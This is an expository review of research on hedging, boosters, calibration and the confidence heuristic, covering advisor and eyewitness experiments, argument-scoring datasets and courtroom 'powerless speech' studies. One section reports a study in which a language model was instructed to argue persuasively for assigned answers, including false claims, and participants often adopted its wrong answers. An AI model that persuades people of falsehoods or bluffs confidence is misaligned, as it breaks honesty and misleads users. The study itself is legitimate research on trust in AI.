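# How expressed confidence and hedging affect the way arguments are scored

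## Hedges, confidence and what an argument score measures

People who judge arguments respond to how sure the writer sounds as well as to the reasons given. A writer can state a claim flatly, strengthen it with a word such as "certainly" or soften it with a word such as "probably". That choice can change the grade an essay receives, the odds that a forum user is persuaded, and the score a language model gives. Linguists have studied the softening words since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how listeners react to them, and computer scientists now count them in large collections of arguments.

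Suppose a city opens a bus lane, and over the following year commutes get shorter. Fuel prices also rose that year, so some drivers may have left their cars at home anyway. A careful analyst puts the chance that the lane shortened commutes at about 70%. A columnist could write this up in three ways:

- Flat: "The bus lane shortened commutes."
- Boosted: "The bus lane clearly shortened commutes."
- Hedged: "The bus lane probably shortened commutes."

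If the score rewards an accurate report of the evidence, the hedged version should score highest, because only it gives the reader a rough idea of how strong the evidence is. A debate coach who wants to persuade an audience might well pick the boosted version, and an editor might like the flat one because it is short.

A hedge, such as "probably", is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, the linguist Ken Hyland (2005) counts any wording as a hedge if it shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically, so a writer can hedge a claim while being quite sure of it. A booster, such as "clearly", raises the writer's commitment. RMIT's *Writing with authority*, a university guide for students, describes boosters as "a kind of rhetorical assertiveness". Hedges and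 boosters are both commonly called epistemic markers.

The flat version conveys some confidence even though it has no marker. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* with a speaker who simply says that Mo will pass the exam. They also note that readers take an unround number as a sign of precision, so "the bus lane shortened commutes by 11.3%" can sound very sure without a booster. Assertiveness means how confident a text sounds to a reader, whatever wording produces that impression.

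A hedge is appropriate when its strength matches the evidence. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a bus lane shortened commutes, "probably" fits, though readers attach different numbers to such words. "It is conceivable that" would be too weak, and "almost certainly" too strong. A booster can also be appropriate if the evidence is overwhelming.

### What writers use hedges for

Reporting uncertainty is only one reason to hedge. A columnist who writes that the lane shortened "most" commutes, or commutes "on weekdays", limits the scope of the claim and may be completely sure of the smaller claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk made a similar distinction in 1982, when they studied how physicians talk to one another. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a collection from a German university, gives their examples. They called a hedge an approximator if it changes the claim itself, as in "His feet were sort of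 blue", and a shield if it changes only how committed the speaker is to the claim, as in "I think his feet were blue". The linguist Skelton objected that the distinction holds only in the abstract, as a property of sentences more than of how people use language. Hübler, who made a similar distinction in 1983, admitted that both kinds serve the same purpose, making a statement more acceptable to the hearer.

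People also hedge to be polite. A tutor who tells a pupil "that's kind of a wrong answer" usually knows that the answer is wrong, and hedges to spare the pupil embarrassment. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2023) studies hedges of this sort in nearly 60 hours of recordings of American teenagers teaching each other algebra. Earlier work on the same kind of tutoring, which the paper reviews, found that in pairs with little rapport, pupils tried and solved more problems when their tutors hedged instructions, at least where the tutors were confident in their own teaching. By contrast, a pupil who says "I think I might have to add 6" signals doubt and saves herself some embarrassment if the answer is wrong.

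Writers also hedge to protect themselves. Hyland describes how researchers use phrases such as "it seems that" or "the data suggest" to limit the damage if a claim later proves wrong. A writer who said "may" can reply that the claim was only tentative. This use gives hedging its bad name, but it overlaps with honest caution, because a researcher with a small sample has good reason both to doubt the result and to fear for her reputation. Hyland warns that it is often impossible to find a single motive for a given hedge.

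How much writers hedge also depends on the conventions of their field and genre. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted 18.5 hedges per thousand words in philosophy and 9.6 in physics. Hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks in the same subjects. Some of that gap reflects real differences in certainty, since textbooks mostly present settled results, but some of it is convention. Conventions can also encourage writers to sound confident. A sociologist told Hyland that he wanted a strong, committed voice in his writing "even when I'm uncertain".

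### Why counting hedges falls short

Much of the research on hedges and scores uses programs that count words and phrases from a list, such as "may", "perhaps" and "I think". Counting them doesn't show which of the motives above a writer had, because the same word can serve any of them. For example, "I think" may express doubt or tact in "I think you have to add ten to both sides", but it expresses neither in "I think that you are an idiot".

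Lists of hedging terms can mix words that express doubt with words that express certainty or neither. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted medical notes with the versions doctors signed off, using a list of 536 hedging terms merged from two earlier sources. Three reviewers judged that 386 of the terms shifted a statement towards uncertainty, 46 towards certainty (including "definitely" and "100% chance") and 104 neither way. Counting all 536 as hedges would therefore have counted some boosters as doubt. The mixture has a historical origin, since George Lakoff, who introduced the term "hedge" in 1972, was interested in words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy" and included "very".

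Ignoring context causes more trouble for a word list than the choice of words does. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) used a list of certainty words to flag sentences in interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, then had a language model classify the same sentences. Of the 547 sentences flagged as certain, the model classed 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral (40.8% in total). One contained the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", in which the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. Another was flagged for the phrase "a certain body", where "certain" does not express confidence. The errors were large enough to produce a false finding. By word count, Dalio's gloomiest months were also his most emphatic, with a correlation of 0.851. With the model's labels, the correlation fell to 0.206, which is not distinguishable from zero over 21 months. Nobody checked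 the model's labels against human ones, so the 40.8% is the rate at which the two methods disagreed, not the list's error rate.

Better rules fix some of these problems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses short lists of high-precision words and ignores a marker if "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. That rule would ignore the "absolutely" in Dalio's "never absolutely". The rule would not help with a polite "perhaps", and the lists leave out "I think".

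The same limits affect research on arguments. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) combines several hedge lists and adds grammatical rules, so that "pretty certain" counts as a hedge and "a pretty cat" does not. But its examples also mark as hedges the "should" in "I should have a right", which is a moral claim, and the "don't know" in "I don't know where I'd be without these sports", which expresses gratitude. When hedged arguments score lower or higher in a study of this kind, part of the effect may come from words that express no doubt.

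People who read in context do much better, but it takes effort. Raphalen and colleagues found that earlier coders of the tutoring recordings had marked nearly every clause with "just" or "would" as a hedge, including "I would kill you!" Two annotators rechecked those clauses after first reaching agreement of at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Calibration

Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on one claim and the evidence for it, while calibration is measured across many claims. A writer is calibrated if their stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove true, so about 70 of every 100 claims given 70% confidence should be true. One claim isn't enough to judge calibration. If the bus lane turns out to have done nothing, the analyst who said 70% may still have been right to say it.

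Imagine three writers who each assess the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true.

| Writer | Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Ben | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Ben | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Cleo | 95% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Cleo is badly overconfident. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana gives every claim the same 60%, so her readers can't tell which ones to rely on. Ben gives different claims different confidence levels, and a reader who acts only on his 90% group will be right nine times out of ten. The usual proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe, rank Ben first, Ana second and Cleo last.

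A writer who puts "may" into every sentence is like Ana. Each hedge can be defended, but the text as a whole is of little use, so a reader has reason to mark it down. Chatbots can be like Cleo. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 67% of the articles, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

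### Four kinds of argument score

Evidence about hedging comes from scores that people produce in very different ways, and a result for one need not carry over to another.

People who rate an argument's quality are not necessarily persuaded by it. Quensel and colleagues use IBM's ArgQ, a collection of 5,300 short arguments. For each argument, 15 to 17 annotators answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech on that side use the argument as it stands. The score is the share who said yes. It doesn't include their reasons, so we can't tell whether an annotator who said no found the claim weak or thought it would be ineffective in a speech. The question is also about how useful an argument is to an advocate, who has little reason to want to show doubt.

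Some scores measure whether an argument changed a reader's mind. Laboratory studies ask for opinions before and after a message. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it, and Quensel and colleagues analyse 11,567 comments from there. A delta shows that one person's opinion shifted, but not whether it moved towards the truth or what silent readers made of the reply. A reply that took the poster from very sure to only fairly sure may not earn a delta.

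A grader using a rubric awards points for criteria fixed in advance. Research on student essays has concentrated on clarity, organisation and the use of evidence, and a grade based on these does not measure whether the writer's confidence fits the evidence. The rubric's wording alone can determine how a hedge is scored. A student who writes "probably" may lose a point under a rubric that requires a clear position but gain one under a rubric that requires students to acknowledge limits.

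The remaining kind of score comes from language models, used as judges or as reward models. A judge grades a text or picks the better of two. A reward model is trained on people's choices between texts, and developers then use its scores to train a system that writes. Unless someone supplies the evidence or a way to look it up, both kinds of model base their scores only on the text and what they learned in training. A reward model's scores also reflect the tastes of the people whose choices it was trained on, but not their reasons.

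The choice of score can reverse a result. Quensel and colleagues found that arguments with more hedges had lower quality ratings in the IBM collection but better odds of a delta on ChangeMyView, at least when they counted hedges rather than measuring them as a share of all words.

### When a lower score is a mistake

Whether a hedge deserves a lower score depends partly on what the rater can see. Suppose a rater has the bus lane data and scores, from 0 to 10, how well it supports the claim that the lane worked. If the scale tracks probability, all three versions of the claim deserve about 7. If she gives the flat version 9 and the hedged one 5, both scores are off by about two points, but the extra points for the flat version are easier to overlook because most discussions of hedging start with the penalty.

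But a rater who has only the sentence can treat "probably" as evidence, since people tend to hedge when they know less. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) reviews experiments in which people answering trivia questions voiced more doubt when they felt they did not know the answer, and listeners read those signs accurately. So it is reasonable for this rater to trust the bus lane claim less after reading "probably". She makes a mistake only if she lowers her trust by more than the word warrants, or if she takes the unhedged version as proof that the writer had better evidence. An experimenter who changes the wording but keeps the hidden evidence the same will record a drop whether or not the rater has made a mistake, so the drop alone doesn't show that she made one.

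The reason for a hedge also matters. If the score is meant to measure support, a polite "perhaps" shouldn't lower it, because politeness doesn't weaken the writer's evidence. A limit on scope should lower the score only if the narrower claim no longer supports the conclusion. For example, "on weekdays" does little harm to a case for the lane, but "on one street" may defeat it. A hedge that makes the claim impossible to prove wrong can justify a lower score even when the claim is literally true.

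If fewer people change their minds after reading the hedged version of an argument, a persuasion score may measure this correctly even if the readers were wrong to hold back. Whether they were wrong depends on what they could reasonably expect from the author. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) summarises several studies in which hedges lowered the perceived soundness of an argument or the credibility of its author, and one in which readers trusted descriptions of medical research more when these contained hedges. Readers may expect more doubt from a medical researcher than from an advocate.

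An experimenter can tell whether raters discount hedged claims fairly or are biased against the wording by varying the evidence and the wording independently. Raters see either strong or weak evidence, and for each, the claim is either stated flatly or hedged. If they mark down a claim with "probably" when the evidence is weak, but mark down the unqualified claim even more, they are responding to the evidence. If "probably" lowers the score by the same amount however strong the evidence is, they are penalizing the word itself.

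## The confidence heuristic and what happens when accuracy can be checked

A reader who sees only the claim that a bus lane "probably" shortened commutes has some reason to trust it less than the same claim without "probably". Similarly, people assume that speakers who sound sure know more or are more often right, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It serves listeners well as long as speakers sound sure only when they have good evidence. Researchers have mostly tested it on advisers and eyewitnesses, since an experimenter can control how often an adviser is right, how sure he sounds and whether the listener learns if he was right.

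### Where the idea comes from

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term "confidence heuristic" in 1995, in a purely theoretical paper. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, explain the model with two friends who are choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better, and the other knows nothing about either place. Both would rather eat together somewhere than fail to agree. The friend with the information will probably speak with more confidence, and the other does well to defer to her even if she never gives her reason.

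The model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that if both assumptions hold, people who want the same outcome can reach the best available decision without exchanging the evidence itself. The result depends on that shared interest. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the customer does, but because he wants to make a sale, the customer has little reason to be impressed when he says confidently that it will last another five years. Persuasive essays are often closer to this case, because the writer's interests may differ from the reader's.

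Pulford and colleagues tested the model under the conditions it requires. Pairs of students tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs, each looking at a police-style composite picture that the partner could not see. One composite closely resembled the suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. The students could talk for up to two minutes, and they earned 40p each for agreeing on the right face, 20p each for agreeing on a wrong one and nothing for disagreeing. Students with the good composite were more confident and won their partner over on 61% of trials, against 32% for those with the poor one. Students with the poor composites picked the suspect 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people in a pilot study who worked alone from the same composites.

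The experimenters varied confidence only by varying the evidence, so some of this persuasion may have come from what the students said about ears and hairstyles. A second experiment gave students less to describe by asking which of two geometric shapes was closer in size to a third. Those with strong evidence prevailed on 86% of trials, against 8% for those with weak evidence. A third experiment gave almost the same result whether pairs sat face to face or typed messages from separate rooms. In the typed chats, students seldom discussed how sure they were. The student with strong evidence proposed an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who proposed first were more likely to get their way even when their evidence was weak. A plain early answer can therefore convey confidence without a booster.

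### Preferring the overconfident adviser

Yates, Price, Lee and Ramirez reached a similar idea through research on forecasting. They proposed in 1996 that people who use forecasts prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities. Price and Stone (2004) tested this proposal in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* and called the habit behind the preference a confidence heuristic, without knowing that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the name.

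In each of three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was overconfident. Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* reports that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers predicted the same number correctly. If each predicted 16 stocks correctly, for example, an adviser who was 90% confident each time would have needed about 22 correct predictions to be well calibrated. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments, and two thirds said they would hire him.

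Price and Stone also looked at why students preferred the more confident adviser. In the second and third experiments, students thought he was more knowledgeable. In the third, they also wrongly credited him with more predictions on the right side of 50%. Both impressions were related to which adviser a student preferred. Price and Stone built a quantitative model on the assumptions that a confident adviser knows more and is right more often, and it reproduced the basic pattern of their results.

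The preference is more reasonable than it looks, because an investor who buys every stock that an adviser rates above 50% would do about equally well with either adviser. The extreme adviser does harm when the investor takes his percentages at face value, for example by staking more money on a stock rated 90%. The students' mistake about his record is more worrying, because they had information about both advisers' accuracy and still misjudged it.

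### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to calculate how much to trust a person's confidence before and after their accuracy is checked. Suppose a city council hires two consultants to forecast whether planned bus lanes will shorten commutes. Dana predicts with 95% confidence that a lane in the north of the city will do so, and Evan predicts with 60% confidence that a similar lane in the south will.

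The council doesn't know whether either consultant's percentages mean anything, so it considers two hypotheses about each consultant. One is that the consultant is calibrated, which gives Dana's forecast a 95% chance of coming true and Evan's 60%. The other is that the percentages are uninformative, and the consultant's forecasts come true half the time, whatever the stated percentage.

If the council thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, the chance that Dana is right is the average of 95% and 50%, or 72.5%, and the chance that Evan is right is 55%. Dana stays ahead as long as the council sees some chance that she is calibrated, because she is no worse than Evan if her numbers are meaningless. Without a track record, then, trusting the more confident consultant is the sensible choice.

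Once the lanes open, the council finds out who was right. It can then update its odds that the consultant is calibrated by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of what happened if the consultant is calibrated, divided by its probability if the consultant's percentages are uninformative.

| Consultant and outcome | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the consultant is calibrated (was 50%) | Chance that the next forecast is right, at the same stated confidence |
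|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (95%), right | 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 | 66% | 79% |
| Evan (60%), right | 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 | 55% | 55% |
| Dana (95%), wrong | 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 | 9% | 54% |
| Evan (60%), wrong | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 | 44% | 54% |

If both are right, Dana gains more credit than Evan. If both are wrong, the council should lose almost all trust in Dana's percentages, while Evan's standing barely changes because he had given himself a 40% chance of being wrong. To make up for one miss, Dana would need four correct forecasts in a row at 95%, and Evan would need two at 60%.

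The same arithmetic shows how Dana could exploit the council. Suppose she is guessing. If nobody ever evaluates the lanes, she keeps her 72.5% as long as she keeps saying 95%, and admitting her uncertainty would only lower it. A single check would catch her only half the time, because a guess is right half the time, and a correct guess makes her look better than before. Three checks would have a seven in eight chance of catching her at least once. So the heuristic can be a good rule for listeners and still reward bluffing, especially when claims are rarely checked.

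However, a bad miss doesn't prove that the council should drop Dana. She may be right 75% of the time when she says "95%". In that case, a miss is still strong evidence that she is miscalibrated, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, but she is a better guide than a calibrated consultant who is right 60% of the time. A council that wants accurate forecasts should correct her numbers and keep listening to her.

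### After a visible mistake

Tenney and colleagues showed in 2007 and 2008 that people respond to mistakes roughly as the example suggests they should. Research on courtroom speech often varies a witness's whole manner of speaking, but Tenney and colleagues varied confidence and accuracy separately, using made-up eyewitness testimony. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports that an error greatly damaged a confident witness's credibility and did much less damage to that of a less confident one. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people initially assume a speaker is calibrated, which favours confident speakers, but drop this assumption when they can compare the speaker's confidence with the facts. This is known as the calibration hypothesis.

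Price and Stone's students had kept preferring the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because calibration was harder to judge in that study. A reader can easily see that a witness was sure and wrong, but comparing two advisers across 24 stocks takes effort. They also noted that yes-or-no questions tie accuracy to confidence. If an adviser says there is a 51% chance that someone weighs more than 150 pounds, and the person weighs 152, the adviser's low confidence makes the answer less accurate. If the question is how much the person weighs, an adviser can give a nearly perfect answer while being unsure of it.

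Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, most of them students, to estimate the weight of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants spread their estimate over ten-pound bands. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length photograph, then named one band, and participants could revise their estimate. Some advisers' confidence ratings averaged 95%, and others' averaged 30%. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Accurate answers earned them tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

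Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones. At the end, participants rated their adviser on a five-point scale for competence, likeability and reliability, among other things. Accurate advisers averaged 4.00 if they had been confident and 3.67 if they had not. Inaccurate advisers averaged 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if not. Overall, confident advisers got no better ratings than unconfident ones. The low rating for confident advisers who were always wrong makes sense. A calibrated adviser who was 95% confident each time would be wrong five times in a row about three times in ten million, compared with about one time in six for an adviser who was 30% confident.

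Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. People moved 84% of the way on average if the adviser was accurate and 54% if not, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Participants judged overconfident advisers more harshly as people, but the study did not show that they gave those advisers' advice less weight than the advice of unconfident advisers who were just as wrong. This may be because the two measures capture different things, or because the measure of movement was less reliable.

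In *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment*, Vullioud and colleagues (2017) argue that speakers who express confidence stake their reputation on a claim, so listeners can reasonably accept it and hold the speaker accountable if it proves wrong. In their experiments, two advisers gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants tended to follow the confident adviser, but they trusted the hesitant one more once the advice proved wrong.

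Speakers can avoid some of this punishment by showing confidence without stating it. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who claimed to be confident with people who only looked and sounded confident. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. After participants saw how everyone had performed, those who had claimed confidence fell below the cautious people, while those who had only shown it generally stayed ahead. They lost this advantage when their confidence was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. The researchers attributed the difference to plausible deniability. Pulford and colleagues' typed chats show that people can convey confidence without a face or voice, but face and voice may still have an effect of their own.

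### When checking is impossible or costs something

In their second experiment, Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people can't easily find out whether an adviser is right. They recruited 377 people for the same task with five photographs. After each photograph, one group learned whether the adviser had been right, another learned nothing, and a third could buy that information for one lottery ticket.

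When feedback was free, the results mostly matched those of the first experiment. Confident but inaccurate advisers again got the lowest ratings (2.39, against 2.98 for unconfident inaccurate ones). Unlike in the first experiment, participants did not rate accurate advisers significantly lower for lacking confidence (4.27, against 4.41 for confident accurate ones).

Without feedback, confidence regained its effect. Confident advisers scored 3.54 and unconfident ones 3.20, whether or not they were accurate. People moved 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% towards that of unconfident ones. Participants showed some caution in their ratings, giving confident advisers 4.41 when they knew them to be accurate but only 3.54 when they could not check. They did not show the same caution in using the advice, as confident, accurate advisers were about equally persuasive whether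 or not participants could see their record.

Most existing argument scores come from people who, like this group, never learned whether the claims were true. They include the annotators who rated IBM's short arguments and, usually, people who compare chatbot answers. The experiment suggests that such raters will respond to confidence even if they would penalize it after seeing the facts. It doesn't show how large the effect on argument scores would be, because its weight estimates came without reasons, and reasons give a rater something else to judge.

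Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it only 22% of the time. Feedback cost one ticket, half the most they could earn from a photograph, so refusing was often sensible. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. In the worked example above, checking Dana can change the council's opinion a great deal, while checking Evan changes it only slightly. This suggests that participants who wanted to learn whether an adviser's confidence meant anything had more reason to check the confident one. A confident adviser benefits from the heuristic and also faces fewer checks that could expose a bluff.

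Confident advisers were again more persuasive in this group, moving people 77% of the way compared with 54%. The whole difference came from participants who never bought feedback. Among those who did, confident and unconfident advisers were about equally persuasive (67% and 68%). Since participants chose whether to buy feedback, the comparison doesn't prove that feedback made them less responsive to confidence. People who care enough to check may also be less impressed by confidence to begin with.

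### Sceptical listeners and advisers who don't adapt

Some listeners judge a speaker less favorably for high confidence even before they see any mistake. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the heuristic predicts. People with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert. The difference disappeared when the situation seemed highly certain. The high scorers' response is reasonable if stock prices and sports results are hard to predict, because someone who claims near certainty about them has probably misjudged the problem.

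Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could seem more expert even after lowering his average confidence, if he varied it more. Listeners have good reason to value variation, as Ana's uniform 60% showed, but it is also easy to fake. An adviser could assign high and low percentages at random and look discerning until someone checked the predictions against the outcomes.

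Other evidence on thoughtful listeners is mixed. Price and Stone found that students who enjoyed thinking hard (a trait called need for cognition) were, if anything, more drawn to the extreme adviser. Pulford and colleagues found no relation between this trait and persuasion. Enjoying hard thinking is different from being able to resist a tempting wrong answer, which may explain part of the disagreement. It would be risky to assume that a careful or educated audience will discount confidence.

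*Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) used four experiments and a survey of professional advisers to test whether advisers tone down their overconfidence when listeners punish it. People who gave their judgments to someone else were more overconfident than people who made them privately, and the gap persisted even after the people they advised had penalised their overconfidence. Van Zant found no sign that advisers were deceiving themselves or sincerely trying to help. They inflated their confidence on purpose when they knew others would judge their competence and when looking competent was in their interest.

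This result weakens a popular explanation of overconfident advice, that advisers exaggerate because customers reward them for it. It also matters for how listeners should respond, because Thomas and McFadyen's model depends on speakers' confidence reflecting what they know. If people routinely express some extra confidence when others are judging them, listeners should discount the confidence they hear from the start, and penalties for individual mistakes may not remove the need to do so.

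### AI assistants that are always wrong

The experiments so far used advice in the form of numbers or short verdicts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied advisers that could argue at length. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The assistant was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and it was allowed to make false claims.

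In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants adopted its answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant felt very unsure about. In the third experiment, it was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

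| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 participants) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 participants) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations only | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations only | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, participants learned to rely less on the assistant that was always wrong, though 61% still sided with it on a question they felt unsure about. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. The third experiment is the better test because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The unhelpful assistant's lead in that experiment, 48% to 38%, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

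Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant was right and left its wording to the model, so their experiments don't measure the effect of confident language. They test the other half of the calibration hypothesis, that listeners need feedback before they can penalize a speaker for mistakes. Trust started high and mostly fell when mistakes were revealed, which fits the idea that people give a speaker the benefit of the doubt at first.

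Some participants in the third experiment saw no argument, only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Among participants who received feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Conversations were more persuasive overall, at 42% against 17% for hints, but the assistant's earlier accuracy had a similar effect in both. Participants may have learned whether the source was a reliable cue without forming any deeper trust in it.

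In a fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, some participants talked to another person, who was told to argue for an assigned answer. Participants adopted the language model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer convincingly, which may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

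A questionnaire at the end of the second experiment suggests that people can doubt an assistant and still follow its advice. Participants who had received no feedback rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.0 for the assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations and 3.0 for the one that had always been right. Participants had still adopted the inaccurate assistant's fifth answer 89% of the time.

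## Powerful and powerless speech styles in court and persuasion experiments

Advisers in the experiments above could state their confidence as a number, but witnesses in court rarely do, so jurors have to judge how sure a witness is from the way she talks. In the 1970s, the anthropologist William O'Barr and colleagues studied how much a witness's way of talking affects what jurors think of her, and much of the early research on hedges grew out of their work.

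### The Durham trials

In the summer of 1974, the researchers taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, and collected more than 150 hours of speech. Observers trained in anthropology and law took notes in court, so that the team could connect how a witness spoke with who the witness was. As Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *The Power of Language*, describe it, some witnesses shared a set of habits:

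- hedges, such as "I think", "it seems like" and "sort of"
- hesitations, such as "uh", "um" and "well"
- polite forms, such as "sir" and "please"
- a questioning tone at the end of plain statements
- intensifiers, such as "very", "definitely" and "surely"

Poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to talk this way, and women did so more often than men. Expert witnesses of both sexes and well-educated white-collar men mostly did not. The researchers therefore called this style powerless, and speech with few of its features powerful. In their invented example, a lawyer asks a witness how long she stayed before the ambulance came. The powerless answer begins "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", and the powerful one is "Twenty minutes."

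The rules of evidence control what a witness may say much more than how she says it. Courts in several American cases had remarked that juries should weigh a witness's apparent uncertainty, among other things. But when the team began, it knew of no earlier studies of how speech style affects legal decisions.

### The same testimony in two styles

Conley and colleagues took a passage of powerless testimony by a woman in a manslaughter trial and turned the case into a civil suit. An ambulance carrying a critically ill patient had collided with a car, the patient had died soon afterwards, and the family was suing for damages. The witness was a friend and neighbour who had been riding in the ambulance. Actors recorded the testimony much as the original witness had given it, then again without most of the powerless features. The researchers made another pair of tapes with a man as the witness.

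Ninety-six students at the University of North Carolina each heard one of the four tapes, then rated the witness on several questions from -5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive).

| Average rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
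| Intelligent | 2.57 | -0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful version did better in all ten comparisons. Nine of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the tenth (how convincing the woman was) just missed it. The powerless style lowered ratings of the woman's intelligence and the man's competence the most. Even so, students on average thought the powerless witnesses were telling the truth. In the same year, Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr also found that powerless speech made witnesses seem less credible.

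These ratings come from students who answered alone, without the discussion a jury would have. Conley and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that jurors' first impressions largely predict a jury's verdict. The ratings also describe the witness, and a juror could think poorly of her and still decide the case her way.

### Too many differences at once

The bigger problem for studying hedges is that the two versions differed in so many ways. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges, compared with 2 in the powerful one, but it also had 73 hesitations compared with 13, and 35 intensifiers compared with none. Only 20 of the 121 features it added were hedges. It also ran two minutes longer. Students may have been reacting mostly to the "uh"s, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the hedges.

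Intensifiers make the results even harder to interpret. A word like "definitely" is normally a booster, but the researchers counted it as powerless because witnesses can use such words so often that a statement without one starts to sound doubtful. Because the powerless style mixes words that lower the speaker's commitment with words that raise it, a penalty for the whole style is not necessarily a penalty for expressing doubt.

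The two versions may not have made quite the same claims, either, although Conley and colleagues write that both contained exactly the same facts. A witness who says "about twenty minutes" commits herself to less than one who says "twenty minutes", and "Yes, I guess I do" is a weaker claim to know the streets than "Yes". Someone who trusts the vaguer answer less may be responding sensibly to what the witness said. But if witnesses who are poor hedge out of habit, as the courtroom recordings suggest they may, jurors who take their hedges as doubt will underrate what they know.

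Later experiments varied the features separately. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) used a simulated trial and found that speakers seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and hesitations. The two features also affected how guilty people thought the defendant was. Hosman's *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies* (1989) added intensifiers and compared each combination with a message in the full powerless style. Hedges and hesitations each affected how authoritative and sociable the speaker seemed, and he found no sign that combining them did extra harm.

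Only two of Hosman's combinations differed significantly from the fully powerless message. Both were low in both hedges and hesitations, and one was high in intensifiers. This suggests that intensifiers did little harm by themselves, and that either hedges or hesitations were enough to bring a speaker close to the full powerless style. But a nonsignificant difference can still be real, so the result doesn't prove that a few hedges are as damaging as the whole style.

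JD Supra's *Don't Hedge*, an article for lawyers, cites a 2019 study by Jones and Strange that also found trial statements more believable without hedge words. The article's advice is for witnesses who hedge without meaning to express uncertainty, for example because it seems more polite. A witness who is unsure has a reason to hedge, even though it may make her less believable.

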